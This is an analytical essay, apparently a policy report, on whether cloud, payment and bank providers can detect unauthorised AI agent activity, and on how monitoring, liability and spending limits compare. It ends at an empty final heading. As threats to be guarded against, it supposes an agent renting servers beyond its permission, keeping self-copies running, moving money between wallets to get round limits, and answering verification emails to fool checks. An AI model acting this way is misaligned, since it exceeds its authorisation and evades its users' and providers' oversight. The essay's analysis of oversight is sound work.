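The second check in the table's last row catches 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest agents. It clears 9,900 of the 10,000 honest agents that the original detector flagged, but misses about one more real case. If software does this check, staff have about 109 alerts left to review.

This works only if the honest agents flagged by the original detector are no more likely than other honest agents to fail the second check. That is hard when both checks use the same records. Suppose the crop-insurance firm approves forty machines for the night after a hailstorm. One program flags the unusual number of machines in the activity log, and another flags the unusual bill. The storm caused both, so the bill adds almost no evidence of wrongdoing. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the honest agents that reached it,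 5,000 false alarms would remain and only about one alert in 560 would be right.

A more useful check would use information the original detector lacked, such as whether the user had approved the rental. The cloud company could check limits the firm had set in advance, or ask someone there. Either would clear the insurer, although an agent that controlled the firm's email might reply itself. The cloud company could also ask the firm's bank about its other payments, but this would link the records that privacy advocates most want to keep apart.

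### What banks' reports lead to

Banks have spent decades looking for rare crimes among ordinary payments. Their software raises an alert, an employee reviews it, and if the payment still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). In the United States these reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Butler's *More SARs, not better ones* counts just over 4.1 million for calendar 2025, but it leaves out follow-up and corrected reports, which add about 20 per cent and probably explain most of the difference.

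Most bank alerts never lead to a report. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found that 19 of the group's members reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept count, the police made further inquiries about a median of 4 per cent of reports. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. Screening for people and companies under sanctions had a median true-match rate of 0.00004 per cent, or one in 2.5 million.

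At one report for every 25 alerts, the 10,000 alerts in the worked example would produce about 400 reports. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report, while FinCEN had estimated 1.98 hours. The 400 reports would take about 8,600 hours by the banks' figure and about 800 by FinCEN's.

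Officials reply that counting inquiries to banks misses most of the ways investigators use the reports. FinCEN's director told bankers in 2019 that review teams read about 60 per cent of all SARs (*Prepared Remarks of FinCEN Director Kenneth A. Blanco*). Officials also searched FinCEN's database about 30,000 times a day, and an investigator who finds a report there may never need to contact the bank. In a survey of six federal agencies for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 per cent of staff said they used bank reports in investigations.

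Critics distinguish between reports that start an investigation and reports that help with one already under way. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 per cent of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division began with a report from a bank or other business, according to FinCEN, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). But in 88.6 per cent of the cases opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one report. Anthony (2026) argues from such figures in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the reports mostly help after the police already suspect someone, when they could get a warrant instead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting law, published the article. FinCEN's other evidence doesn't settle how often reports start investigations. The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to reports, but FinCEN doesn't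 say how many of those cases began with one. In FinCEN's survey of database users, 86 per cent said the data had helped them open a new case, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's value.

For agents, too, the records a cloud company already keeps can help explain a known incident without anyone scanning them in advance. The added burden of constant scanning is justified only if it reveals incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed.

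US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4 per cent of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The government set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold, about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent a year. A fixed limit on AI agents' spending could go out of date much faster if agents started making larger purchases.

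The dispute continues because records of what happens to the reports are poor. Auditors found in 2022 that the police gave FinCEN limited data on how they used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). In 2024, GAO said the government would benefit from a consistent way to track the outcomes of its work against illicit finance.

European figures are no easier to interpret. Hürriyet Daily News' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs* reported that banks there flagged almost one million transactions in 2014 and that investigators followed up one in ten. Germany's financial intelligence unit received 374,693 reports in 2025 and sent 67,024 analyses to other authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026). Those numbers don't give a follow-up rate because one analysis can combine several reports, as FIU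 Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024* explains. About 96 per cent of the feedback from German prosecutors concerned cases they had dropped. The unit says its information often helps investigate the crime that produced the money, even when the laundering case fails.

Britain's National Crime Agency notes that tax officials, local police and a government department may all use the same suspicious activity report. The government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* links suspicious activity reports to 36 per cent of the value of assets that authorities denied to criminals in the year to 2023.

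None of these figures is a false positive rate, because a report that nobody reads may describe a real crime, and the police may investigate someone who turns out to be innocent. But bank monitoring shows that a system can produce millions of reports a year for decades without anyone establishing how many were accurate.

### Why ordinary agent behaviour looks like fraud

Card-security systems treat odd hours, distant locations and rapid purchases as warning signs, but all three are normal for an agent. An agent may also retry within seconds if a seller's server is slow to respond, and a burst of small payments looks like the work of a thief testing stolen card numbers.

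Many small payments can also look like structuring, the splitting of large sums to avoid reporting limits. Structuring accounted for 18 per cent of alerts at the banks that told the Bank Policy Institute what their alerts concerned. Money that circulates among linked wallets is another sign of laundering, and most x402 payments on Base seem to fit that pattern.

Cloud companies similarly struggle to tell legitimate use from theft. A firm that starts forty machines at ten at night and deletes them at dawn may be running a hail model, but a thief using the firm's stolen key to mine cryptocurrency could leave much the same log.

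Some payment systems would give fraud software fewer small payments to flag by mistake. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, lets an agent set money aside at the start of a session and pay for a service as it uses it. Signed vouchers record the charges outside the blockchain (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). An outside observer would therefore find fewer false patterns, but also less evidence of a real theft.

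Comparing agents with other agents, instead of with people, should also reduce false alarms. Card networks can do this when a token marks the buyer as an agent. But normal behaviour may change overnight when a company updates its model. If an update made 5 per cent of a million agents retry more often, and the detector flagged each of them as suspicious, it would raise 50,000 false alarms at once. That is five times the monthly total in the worked example, so a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent may be optimistic.

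### What a false alarm costs the user

The harm to a wrongly flagged user depends on what the provider stops. A ten-minute hold on a concert ticket purchase is usually just a nuisance. If a cloud company freezes the insurer's account on the night after a hailstorm, the insurer may have no estimate of its losses by morning. The man with Parkinson's might be unable to pay for his repeat prescription if the bank froze his own card as well as his agent's. The bank could avoid this by suspending only the agent's token.

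Suppose each freeze costs the user an average of $50 in delay and lost purchases. Freezing every flagged agent in the worked example would cost honest users $500,000 a month, or about $50,000 for each real case caught. With the independent second check, the total would fall to $5,000, or about $560 per real case. The harm would fall unevenly, because the habits that trigger one false alarm will probably trigger another. A firm that always rents its machines at night could lose access month after month, while most users would never have a problem.

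An explanation would help the user resolve the problem. US banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, but the Federal Reserve's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) clarifies that they may discuss a suspicious payment with the customer. They may also say that they intend to close the account because of it, provided they don't reveal that a report exists. A bank could ask the insurer about an unusually large payment to a cloud company, for example. The statement doesn't require banks to have these conversations, and it doesn't cover cloud companies.

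Users can face extra scrutiny even if monitoring never flags them. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute study had classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. The median bank had filed reports on roughly 6 per cent of its high-risk customers and received police inquiries about 0.3 per cent. If banks treated owning an agent as a sign of high risk, they would apply this scrutiny to millions of people, nearly all of them honest.

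### When many false alarms are worth raising

Supporters of monitoring can reply that catching a rare event may justify thousands of false alarms if the event is harmful enough. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, each 30-minute review costs $20, and finding one real case in the worked example costs about $20,000. That would be worth spending to stop an agent from copying itself, since ten copies could spend $144,000 a month on servers alone, but not to catch an agent that had only added $160 to its user's bill. If only one real case in a hundred would have led to serious harm, preventing that harm would need to be worth about $2 million to justify the reviews.

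The reply is strongest when each alarm triggers a minor, reversible response. A message asking the user to confirm a rental might take a minute to answer, so 10,000 false alarms would use about 170 hours of users' time. Freezing 10,000 accounts would do much more damage, and unfreezing them would not undo a missed deadline. Stablecoin payments are hard to recover, so a provider would have to hold a suspicious one before it went through.

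*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same trade-off in computer security. Acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies that include a waiting time. How long a provider can wait depends on what the agent is doing. Forty servers could finish the hail model in 12 minutes, before anyone had reviewed the alert. An agent that wanted to keep copies of itself running would have to keep renting servers for weeks, leaving time for more evidence to appear.

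Frequent false alarms can make reviewers less careful, even when each alarm is cheap to review. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms that were usually wrong, even when they had time to investigate them all. Suppose reviewers saw a thousand false alerts for every true one and mistakenly dismissed half of the true ones. The system would then catch about five of the ten agents, at a cost of about $40,000 per agent caught. AI could make each review cheaper, but Butler expects its use in banks to produce more reports without making them more useful, partly because regulators punish banks for failing to file reports but not for filing too many.

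## Do providers have reason to monitor customers who pay them?

Banks file so many reports because the law penalizes them for failing to report. Most suppliers of AI agents face no such law, and when an agent rents forty servers without permission, the cloud company still earns money from the rental.

A company that maximizes profit will add monitoring until the next unit costs more, in staff and lost revenue, than it saves in expected fines, fraud losses and damage to its reputation. An expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If an agent uses rented servers to attack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the loss, so the cloud company has too little reason to look for such agents, a result economists would call under-monitoring.

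### Two reviewers or four

Suppose a cloud company can hire reviewers at $120,000 a year each to look for unauthorised rentals. Each incident costs the company $15,000 and outsiders $45,000. The first reviewer catches the obvious cases, and each additional reviewer catches fewer.

| Reviewer | Extra incidents prevented | Saving to the company | Saving to everyone, company included |
|---|---|---|---|
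| First | 20 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Second | 10 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Third | 5 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Fourth | 3 | $45,000 | $180,000 |
| Fifth | 1 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The company hires two reviewers because a third would cost it more than they would save it. If it counted everyone's losses, it would hire four. The two additional reviewers would cost $240,000 and prevent $480,000 of harm.

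Lost revenue widens the gap between the company's interest in monitoring and society's. If each reviewer's questions also drove away customers worth $40,000 in profit, the second reviewer would cost the company $160,000 and save it $150,000, so it would hire only one. Society would lose much less than the company, since most of those customers would rent from a rival.

Monitoring also hurts honest customers through exposure and false alarms, but the company takes this harm into account only if they leave. If each reviewer caused $100,000 of such harm, three reviewers would be best for society, not four. If each caused $500,000, one would be best, and the company's two would be too many. Providers are therefore likely to monitor too little only where the harm to outsiders is large compared with the harm monitoring does to customers.

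### When a fine discourages looking

The authorities could fine the company for the harm to outsiders. If they learn of one incident in five, a fine of $225,000 would make the company expect to pay $45,000 for each. But fines of this kind can backfire, as Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. They studied strict liability, under which a firm pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it has been. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, which lowers the firm's expected fines, but it also produces evidence of the wrongdoing that still occurs, which raises them.

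In their example, if the firm doesn't monitor, five employees break the rules and the authorities discover each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor, only three employees break the rules, but the probability of discovery rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

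The law could instead punish only firms that fail to monitor. A firm that monitored as required would then not be punished for what it found. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring was enough, but Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly drafted duty would produce some monitoring, while strict liability might produce none. Under a duty alone, however, a firm that has met it can ignore the harm that remains, and so may sell too much of a risky service. Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine the two approaches, with high penalties that are reduced substantially, though not to zero, for firms that monitor, investigate and report.

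Strict liability is better at encouraging measures that block wrongdoing without producing evidence of it, such as warehouse locks or controls on who can pay out cash. The firm usually knows better than a court which of these measures will work.

The argument applies quite closely to the crop-insurance firm, which directs its agent much as it would an employee and whose own logs could prove what the agent did. It applies less closely to a cloud company, which doesn't direct its customers' agents and often isn't liable for what they do. Still, a cloud company that looked for unauthorised agents, found one and let it run would struggle to claim afterwards that it didn't know, so its lawyers might advise it not to look.

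### When a fine produces too many reports

High fines can also lead to too much reporting. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled a bank that sees imperfect signs of money laundering and decides which payments to report. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a payment that the government later prosecutes as laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent one.

In a simplified version, suppose a report costs the bank $800, or 20 hours at $40 an hour. If the bank doesn't report a suspicious-looking payment, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being prosecuted and fined. For an ordinary-looking payment, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Once the fine exceeds $80,000, the bank will report the suspicious payment, and investigators will know where to look. Once it exceeds $8 million, the bank will report the ordinary payment too, and investigators will know no more than if it had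 reported neither.

Cheaper reporting makes this worse. If software wrote the report for $8, the bank would start reporting ordinary payments once the fine passed $80,000. Takáts therefore suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a bank that doesn't report is already more likely to be fined.

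American figures were consistent with the theory. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Two trends over so few years can't show that one caused the other.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging about supervision. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase wasn't confined to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, because inspectors can object to careless reporting, which fines for missed cases don't discourage.

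Takáts also assumed that the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. A cloud company could send more, such as the list of forty machines and the user's limit of one. Investigators could then rank the reports, but they would also learn more about every customer the company had flagged by mistake.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank's American business is a well-documented case of a company that limited monitoring to save money. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, and as part of the plea it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true.

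Managers worked under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", in which no department's budget should grow from year to year. The bank spent less on fighting money laundering in the United States in 2021 than in 2018, although its American profits rose by about 26 per cent. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not check 92 per cent of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. Many of these were low-risk, but nobody at the bank had systematically reviewed the decision to exclude them since 2008.

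The bank also adjusted its software to save reviewers' time. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no new detection rules and removed at least nine. Executives approved changes to the thresholds for high-risk countries only if the changes wouldn't increase false alarms. For Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, the rules flagged deposits above $10,000 in five days, although the bank let personal customers move only $10,000 in thirty days. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and one of them gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

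Weak monitoring eventually cost the bank $3.1 billion in combined penalties (Fortune, 2024). But in 2013, regulators had fined it only $37.5 million for failing to report a fraud involving about $900 million of suspicious activity. A manager who took that fine as a guide could have concluded that weak monitoring would cost the bank little.

TD's case shows that a tight budget can hold back monitoring for a decade despite a legal duty, regular examinations and repeated internal warnings. TD is the largest bank to have pleaded guilty to such violations, though, so its case doesn't show how most banks behave. Most cloud companies have no comparable duty, so they have less to fear from a regulator. They do have an advantage over banks in finding unauthorised agents, because a user whose agent overspends will usually complain on seeing the bill, whereas a launderer wants the bank to keep quiet.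 That advantage disappears if the agent runs on its own money, since there would be no user to complain.

### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles about Meta based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. According to the documents, Meta expected about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold stayed on the platform and paid higher prices.

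The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion but earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. According to one document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. In early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, about $135 million over six months.

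Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate advertisements, but didn't give a corrected one. He said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also said that the higher prices made scammers less competitive, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

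A high threshold for bans may be meant to protect honest advertisers. If the software's estimates are accurate, a 95 per cent threshold means that no more than one ban in 20 hits an honest advertiser. But the same rule would be useless for rare events. In the earlier example of ten unauthorised agents among ten million, only one alert in 12 was right even after an independent second check. A provider using that threshold would never act on those alerts, although it could still ask the user to confirm the rental.

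Meta chose to verify every advertiser only where the law required it. It had estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8 per cent of revenue. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

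Taiwan's government says investment-scam advertisements fell by 96 per cent, though it had also taken measures besides verification. In Meta's tests, verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it. But Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, because its system showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries.

A cloud company would be more tempted to overlook an agent the longer it stayed. Thirty-nine unauthorised servers running for one eight-hour night would bring in $6,240, which is probably much less than the insurer's future business is worth, so the company has good reason to keep the insurer happy. But if ten copies of an agent together paid $144,000 a month, on time, the company would have a financial reason to keep them as customers.

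### Criminals who rent cloud accounts

Some hosting companies profit from not monitoring their customers. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes "bulletproof" hosts, which lease servers to cybercriminals and protect them with permissive rules, slow handling of complaints and layers of resellers. Intel 471 sells intelligence about such groups, so it benefits from interest in the threat. An unauthorised agent could use the same hosts, and a monitoring duty on ordinary cloud companies wouldn't cover them.

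Criminal businesses use cloud accounts too. In June 2026, the Russian technology site CNews reported the takedown of an account belonging to HuiOne, a Cambodian conglomerate linked to large-scale cryptocurrency laundering (*Нейтрализован облачный аккаунт близких к власти преступников из Камбоджи с сетью Telegram-каналов*, 2026). In September, Microsoft and Google took down a $66 million criminal marketplace that sold virtual machines. Cawley credits the takedown to "signal sharing", in which companies pass warning signs to one another (*Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines*, 2026).

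These cases confirm that criminals can obtain computing power and that large companies sometimes act against them. They are weak evidence of how hard cloud companies look, because a takedown doesn't show how many similar customers remain. Both cases involved organised crime that had already attracted attention. A single agent that rented too many servers would leave much fainter signs, and companies that shared such faint signs would also pass on information about many honest customers.

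Pressure in one place can move a problem elsewhere, as happened with Meta's advertisements. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research by the economist Alessandro Peri and a co-author on how rules against money laundering in one part of the world can push the laundering into another. Similarly, if one large cloud company started to question unusual rentals, an agent could rent from another, and the first company would lose revenue without making anyone safer. A company may therefore be willing to monitor only if its rivals must do the same.

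### Losses that providers already bear

Providers have some reasons of their own to monitor paying customers. If a thief's agent rents forty servers for eight hours with a stolen card, the cardholder's bank can take back the $6,400, leaving the cloud company unpaid for the machines and electricity it supplied. If the agent uses a hijacked account, the company must forgive the bill or pursue a customer it would like to keep. Providers therefore have financial reasons to check new cards, restrict new accounts and query sudden jumps in use. Card networks can also penalise, and eventually expel, banks and merchants with too much fraud.

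This protection is weakest in the cases that worry safety advocates most. A user who gave an agent a card may struggle to show that a particular payment was unauthorised. A stablecoin transfer is hard to reverse, so a host that accepts stablecoins can keep the money even if the agent stole it.

Cloud providers' suppliers can also demand monitoring. In November 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reportedly began asking "neoclouds", cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before allocating any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites The Information, a technology publication, for this. Nvidia declined to comment. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia's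 chips had refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms.

A supplier of scarce chips has great power over a neocloud, which can't grow without them. But the demands came as the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so the threat of legal trouble probably explains them better than concern for outsiders does.

The neoclouds have resisted Nvidia's limits on whom they can serve. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, which one company said would "definitely hurt business". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes a later reported plan to let partners lease chips only to customers Nvidia had approved.

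A customer list would do little to reveal an unauthorised agent, because it would show the insurer's name and perhaps its expected use, but not what the insurer had allowed its agent to rent. The list would also give Nvidia commercially valuable information about its buyers' businesses. Small resellers had a similar fear when the US government proposed identity checks for cloud customers.

### Comparing the remedies

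Shared liability gives a provider more reason to monitor its customers. If the cloud company in the example had to pay half of outsiders' losses, each incident would cost it $37,500. A third reviewer would then save it $187,500 and be worth hiring, but a fourth would save only $112,500. Liability can cost a provider much more than a fine. Reuters found that Meta expected to lose as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses.

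Liability works best when victims can discover the harm themselves, as they can with a stolen card. The provider then gains little by not looking, because victims will bring claims anyway. If only the provider's logs would reveal the harm, the provider can avoid claims by not looking, which is the problem Arlen and Kraakman identified.

Penalty discounts for companies that report themselves can reduce that problem if they are large enough. TD's criminal penalty was 20 per cent lower because the bank partly cooperated once investigators were involved. A discount of that size wouldn't persuade a company to come forward. A company with a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to pay, on average, 20 per cent of the penalty if it stayed silent, compared with 80 per cent if it confessed.

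Safe harbours offer more certainty, because a provider that takes the listed steps escapes punishment. Takáts proposed a period without fines for banks that report well, to remove the pressure to report everything. But companies may take the steps only on paper. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) notes that parts of TD's programme "appeared adequate on paper". A safe harbour that required only written policies and a qualified officer might have protected TD.

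Audits can show whether the steps work if the company can't prepare for them. Reuters reported that Meta identified the terms Japanese regulators searched for in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. Stone replied that this wasn't misleading because the company had removed those ads from its platforms altogether. But the regulators' searches no longer gave them a fair sample of what users saw.

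An auditor could test a cloud company by opening accounts there. It might register an account with a limit of one server, start forty, and time the company's response. The company wouldn't know which account was the test, and the auditor wouldn't need to see any real customer's records. The method would work only for warning signs the auditor had thought to imitate.

TD must also accept an independent monitor for three years. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that outside monitors hired by the firm would be effective, because they know less than employees and the firm can withhold information from them or quietly agree with them to overlook problems. TD's experience supports this doubt. Consultants warned the bank about weaknesses in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and it left the main ones in place. A monitor who answers to the government has more power but may need to see many customers' records, and is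 too expensive to impose on a small host that has done nothing wrong.

Employees often know about the neglect. One TD store manager wrote to another about the cash deposits: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) examines rewards for employees who give supervisory authorities valuable information about serious failures of this kind. An employee can report that a cloud company ignores its alarms while revealing little about the customers who set them off. Rewards would achieve less where no rule required the company to respond to alarms.

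### One company for the model, the cloud and the payment

These incentives change if the same company supplies the insurer's model, servers and wallet. Its records would include the analyst's request for one server, the command that started forty and the payment for all of them. It could identify the other thirty-nine as excess without asking the bank or anyone else. It would also have more reason to monitor its servers, because it would bear more of the losses, including those from fraud in its payment business.

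But an integrated company would have more to lose by acting. Closing the insurer's account would cost it model subscriptions and payment fees as well as server rentals. And if its own model had started the forty servers, its logs would be evidence of a fault in its product. Unlike an independent cloud company, it has reason to protect the model's reputation, and it is much closer to the firm in Arlen and Kraakman's example, whose monitoring uncovers wrongdoing for which it must answer.

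A company that sells both cloud services and AI models could also use monitoring against competitors. If a rule allowed cloud companies to restrict suspicious agents, such a company could question rivals' agents more often than its own, and outsiders would struggle to tell caution from favouritism. An auditor could run the same test with several companies' models and compare how the cloud company responds. A customer such as an insurer could protect itself by buying its servers and its AI model from different companies, but each supplier would then have only part of the record.

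## Can spending limits replace monitoring?

Supporters of limits argue that it is better to restrict what an agent can do than to watch everything it does. For example, an insurer that limits its agent to one server doesn't have to rely on the cloud company to notice that the agent is using forty. The user, who bears much of the loss, sets the limit, and simple software enforces it. The software doesn't judge whether an agent is honest, so it avoids the many false alarms that such judgments can produce when dishonest agents are rare. It also acts immediately, without waiting for anyone to review an alert.

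Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which introduced signed mandates, rests on this reasoning. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop outsiders from manipulating an agent through the text it reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". Gong makes an economic case for what he calls bounded autonomy. He argues that agents become more useful as people can safely delegate a wider range of actions to them, and that limits make this delegation safe.

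### From prepaid balances to signed mandates

The simplest limit is a prepaid balance. The user puts $200 in a wallet with no link to a bank account or credit line, and the agent can spend only that. A limit on each payment prevents the agent from losing the whole balance in one mistake. A daily or monthly limit caps total spending over that period, but the wallet has to keep a running total. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a design for crypto wallets, includes such a total because payments that are acceptable individually can add up to a large loss.

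A list of allowed sellers stops the agent from paying anyone else. The user can also require approval for purchases above a certain sum, so the agent can buy a $3 dataset on its own but must ask before spending $180 on concert seats. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* describes Visa tools that offer dollar limits, restrictions on the type of merchant and approval prompts. If the approval threshold is too low, users may receive so many prompts that they stop reading them.

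Cloud quotas limit the number of machines rather than the amount of money spent. If the quota is one server, the cloud company refuses to start a second. Credentials can also expire, so a key issued for one night is useless the next week to an agent or thief who kept it.

Spending limits work only if the agent can't change them. An insurer that gave its agent the main key to its cloud account might also have let it request a higher quota. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends that wallets check limits, recipients and deadlines before signing a payment. Checking beforehand matters most for stablecoin payments, which are hard to reverse.

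A mandate combines several limits in one signed document. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can use one while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts the limits, such as a maximum price, a list of sellers and an expiry time.
2. A trusted screen, run by ordinary software with no AI model, shows the draft to the user and obtains a signed approval.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller signs the resulting order.
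4. The agent signs a second mandate for that order, using a key that the first mandate names.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the user's limits before releasing it, and the seller checks the order.

The sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows up to $200, names one seller and expires after an hour. The agent uses it for a $199 purchase. A mandate can also set a total budget for repeated payments, but whoever checks it must then keep track of earlier payments. A mandate restricts spending only in the ways someone has specified. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that one of AP2's sample agents, meant for purchases that the user approves in person, left the limits blank.

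### An agent with $200 a month and one server

Suppose the crop-insurance firm gives its agent $200 a month, a $50 limit on each payment, and a cloud quota of one server. The server costs $20 an hour, and the cloud company charges the agent's wallet every hour.

| Limit | The most the agent can do | What the enforcer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| $200 a month | Lose $200, or rent a server for ten hours | The total spent so far this month |
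| $50 a payment | Lose $50 in a single mistake | The amount of this payment |
| One server | Run one machine at a time | How many machines are running now |

The wallet company enforces the first two limits, and the cloud company enforces the third. Neither needs to know that the agent bought weather data or modelled hail. To enforce a list of allowed sellers, the wallet company would also need to know who the agent was paying, but it usually knows that anyway.

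An agent trying to keep a copy of itself running on this server could pay for only ten of the month's 720 hours. But if it moved $200 to another wallet every month, it would have $2,400 after a year. It could also spend $200 on the last day of one month and another $200 the next morning, unless the limit applied to any 30-day period.

The protection depends on how the cloud company bills. If it sent the insurer an invoice instead of charging the wallet, the monthly cap wouldn't apply to the server. The quota would still limit the agent to one machine, but running that machine all month would cost $14,400. A quota should also specify the machine's size, since servers range from small to very large.

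Tight limits interfere with legitimate work. An eight-hour run of the hail model costs $160, which leaves $40 of the $200 limit for data. After a second hailstorm in the same month, the agent would have to stop until someone at the firm raised the limit. If the firm set the limit at $2,000 to avoid this, it could lose ten times as much.

### What the bank doesn't know

A spending limit in a wallet doesn't show the user's bank what the user approved. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If a user asked for seats under $200 and the agent paid $240, the bank would see an ordinary card payment. Speakers discussed this gap in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. An enforcement attorney from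 New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but someone would still have to establish what the instructions were.

The user could partly close the gap by giving the spending limit directly to the bank or card network. That would reveal one more number to a company that already sees the payments. Visa has built a way to set, change and cancel a user's instructions through its own systems.

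A price limit is only part of most instructions. If the agent spent $180 on seats for Sunday instead of Saturday, the bank could recognise the mistake only if it knew which day the user wanted. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent, announced in March 2026, records such details. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, says in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that it records the consumer's specific instructions and reveals only the minimum each party needs, though this is the company's description of its own product. According to project documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, software enforces the amount and the seller, while product details such as brand and size only provide context. The record might therefore help settle a dispute about the Sunday seats even if it didn't prevent the purchase.

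Sharing mandates also exposes the user's instructions to more companies. AP2 sends the payment mandate to the company that supplies the payment credential, the card network and the seller's payment processor. The seller receives a separate mandate, and UCP, a companion standard for online shopping, requires it to contain the full order. The agent may withhold limits that a particular check doesn't require, but a company that compares a $180 payment with a $200 limit learns both numbers unless cryptography hides them.

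AP2 keeps the order and the payment in separate mandates but lets companies agree to share them more widely. If they did, the bank in the earlier Parkinson's example, which now sees "kitchen shop, $34", could learn that the customer bought weighted cutlery. Sharing full mandates to improve control over agents would undo much of the privacy that spending limits were supposed to protect.

In October 2026, large US banks decided to let outside agents view customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Two industry leaders had warned in June that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer, as Pape reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026). The banks' rule is in effect a spending limit of zero. It protects the customer's money but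 still lets the agent read the customer's payment history.

### How well limits have held up in tests

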